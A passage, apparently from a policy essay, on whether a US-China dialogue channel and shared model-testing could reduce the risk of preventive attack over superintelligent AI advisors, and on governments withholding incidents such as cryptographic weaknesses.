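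The channel does much less to reduce the risk of preventive attack, because the fear behind such an attack may be accurate. If Washington used the channel to announce that an American laboratory was about to finish a superintelligent advisor, a promise not to exploit the advisor would still face the commitment problem. The announcement might also raise Beijing's estimate of the danger above the one-in-six threshold from the example in the first section.

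The other part of the dialogue, sharing ways to test models, is more likely to make a halt possible. If both governments ran the same tests and saw the same alarming results, each would have reason to think that the other also feared a disaster. Abraham and colleagues consider this shared understanding necessary. But the tests could also show that an advisor was easy to control, which would give each government one less reason to stop.

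Governments may also keep quiet about the incidents that matter most. American agencies secretly told Britain about the cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026. A similar warning to China would have helped it protect its networks, but would also have deprived American spies of a possible way into them. Unless the two governments agree in advance whether such a discovery counts as an incident, either can decide that it does not.
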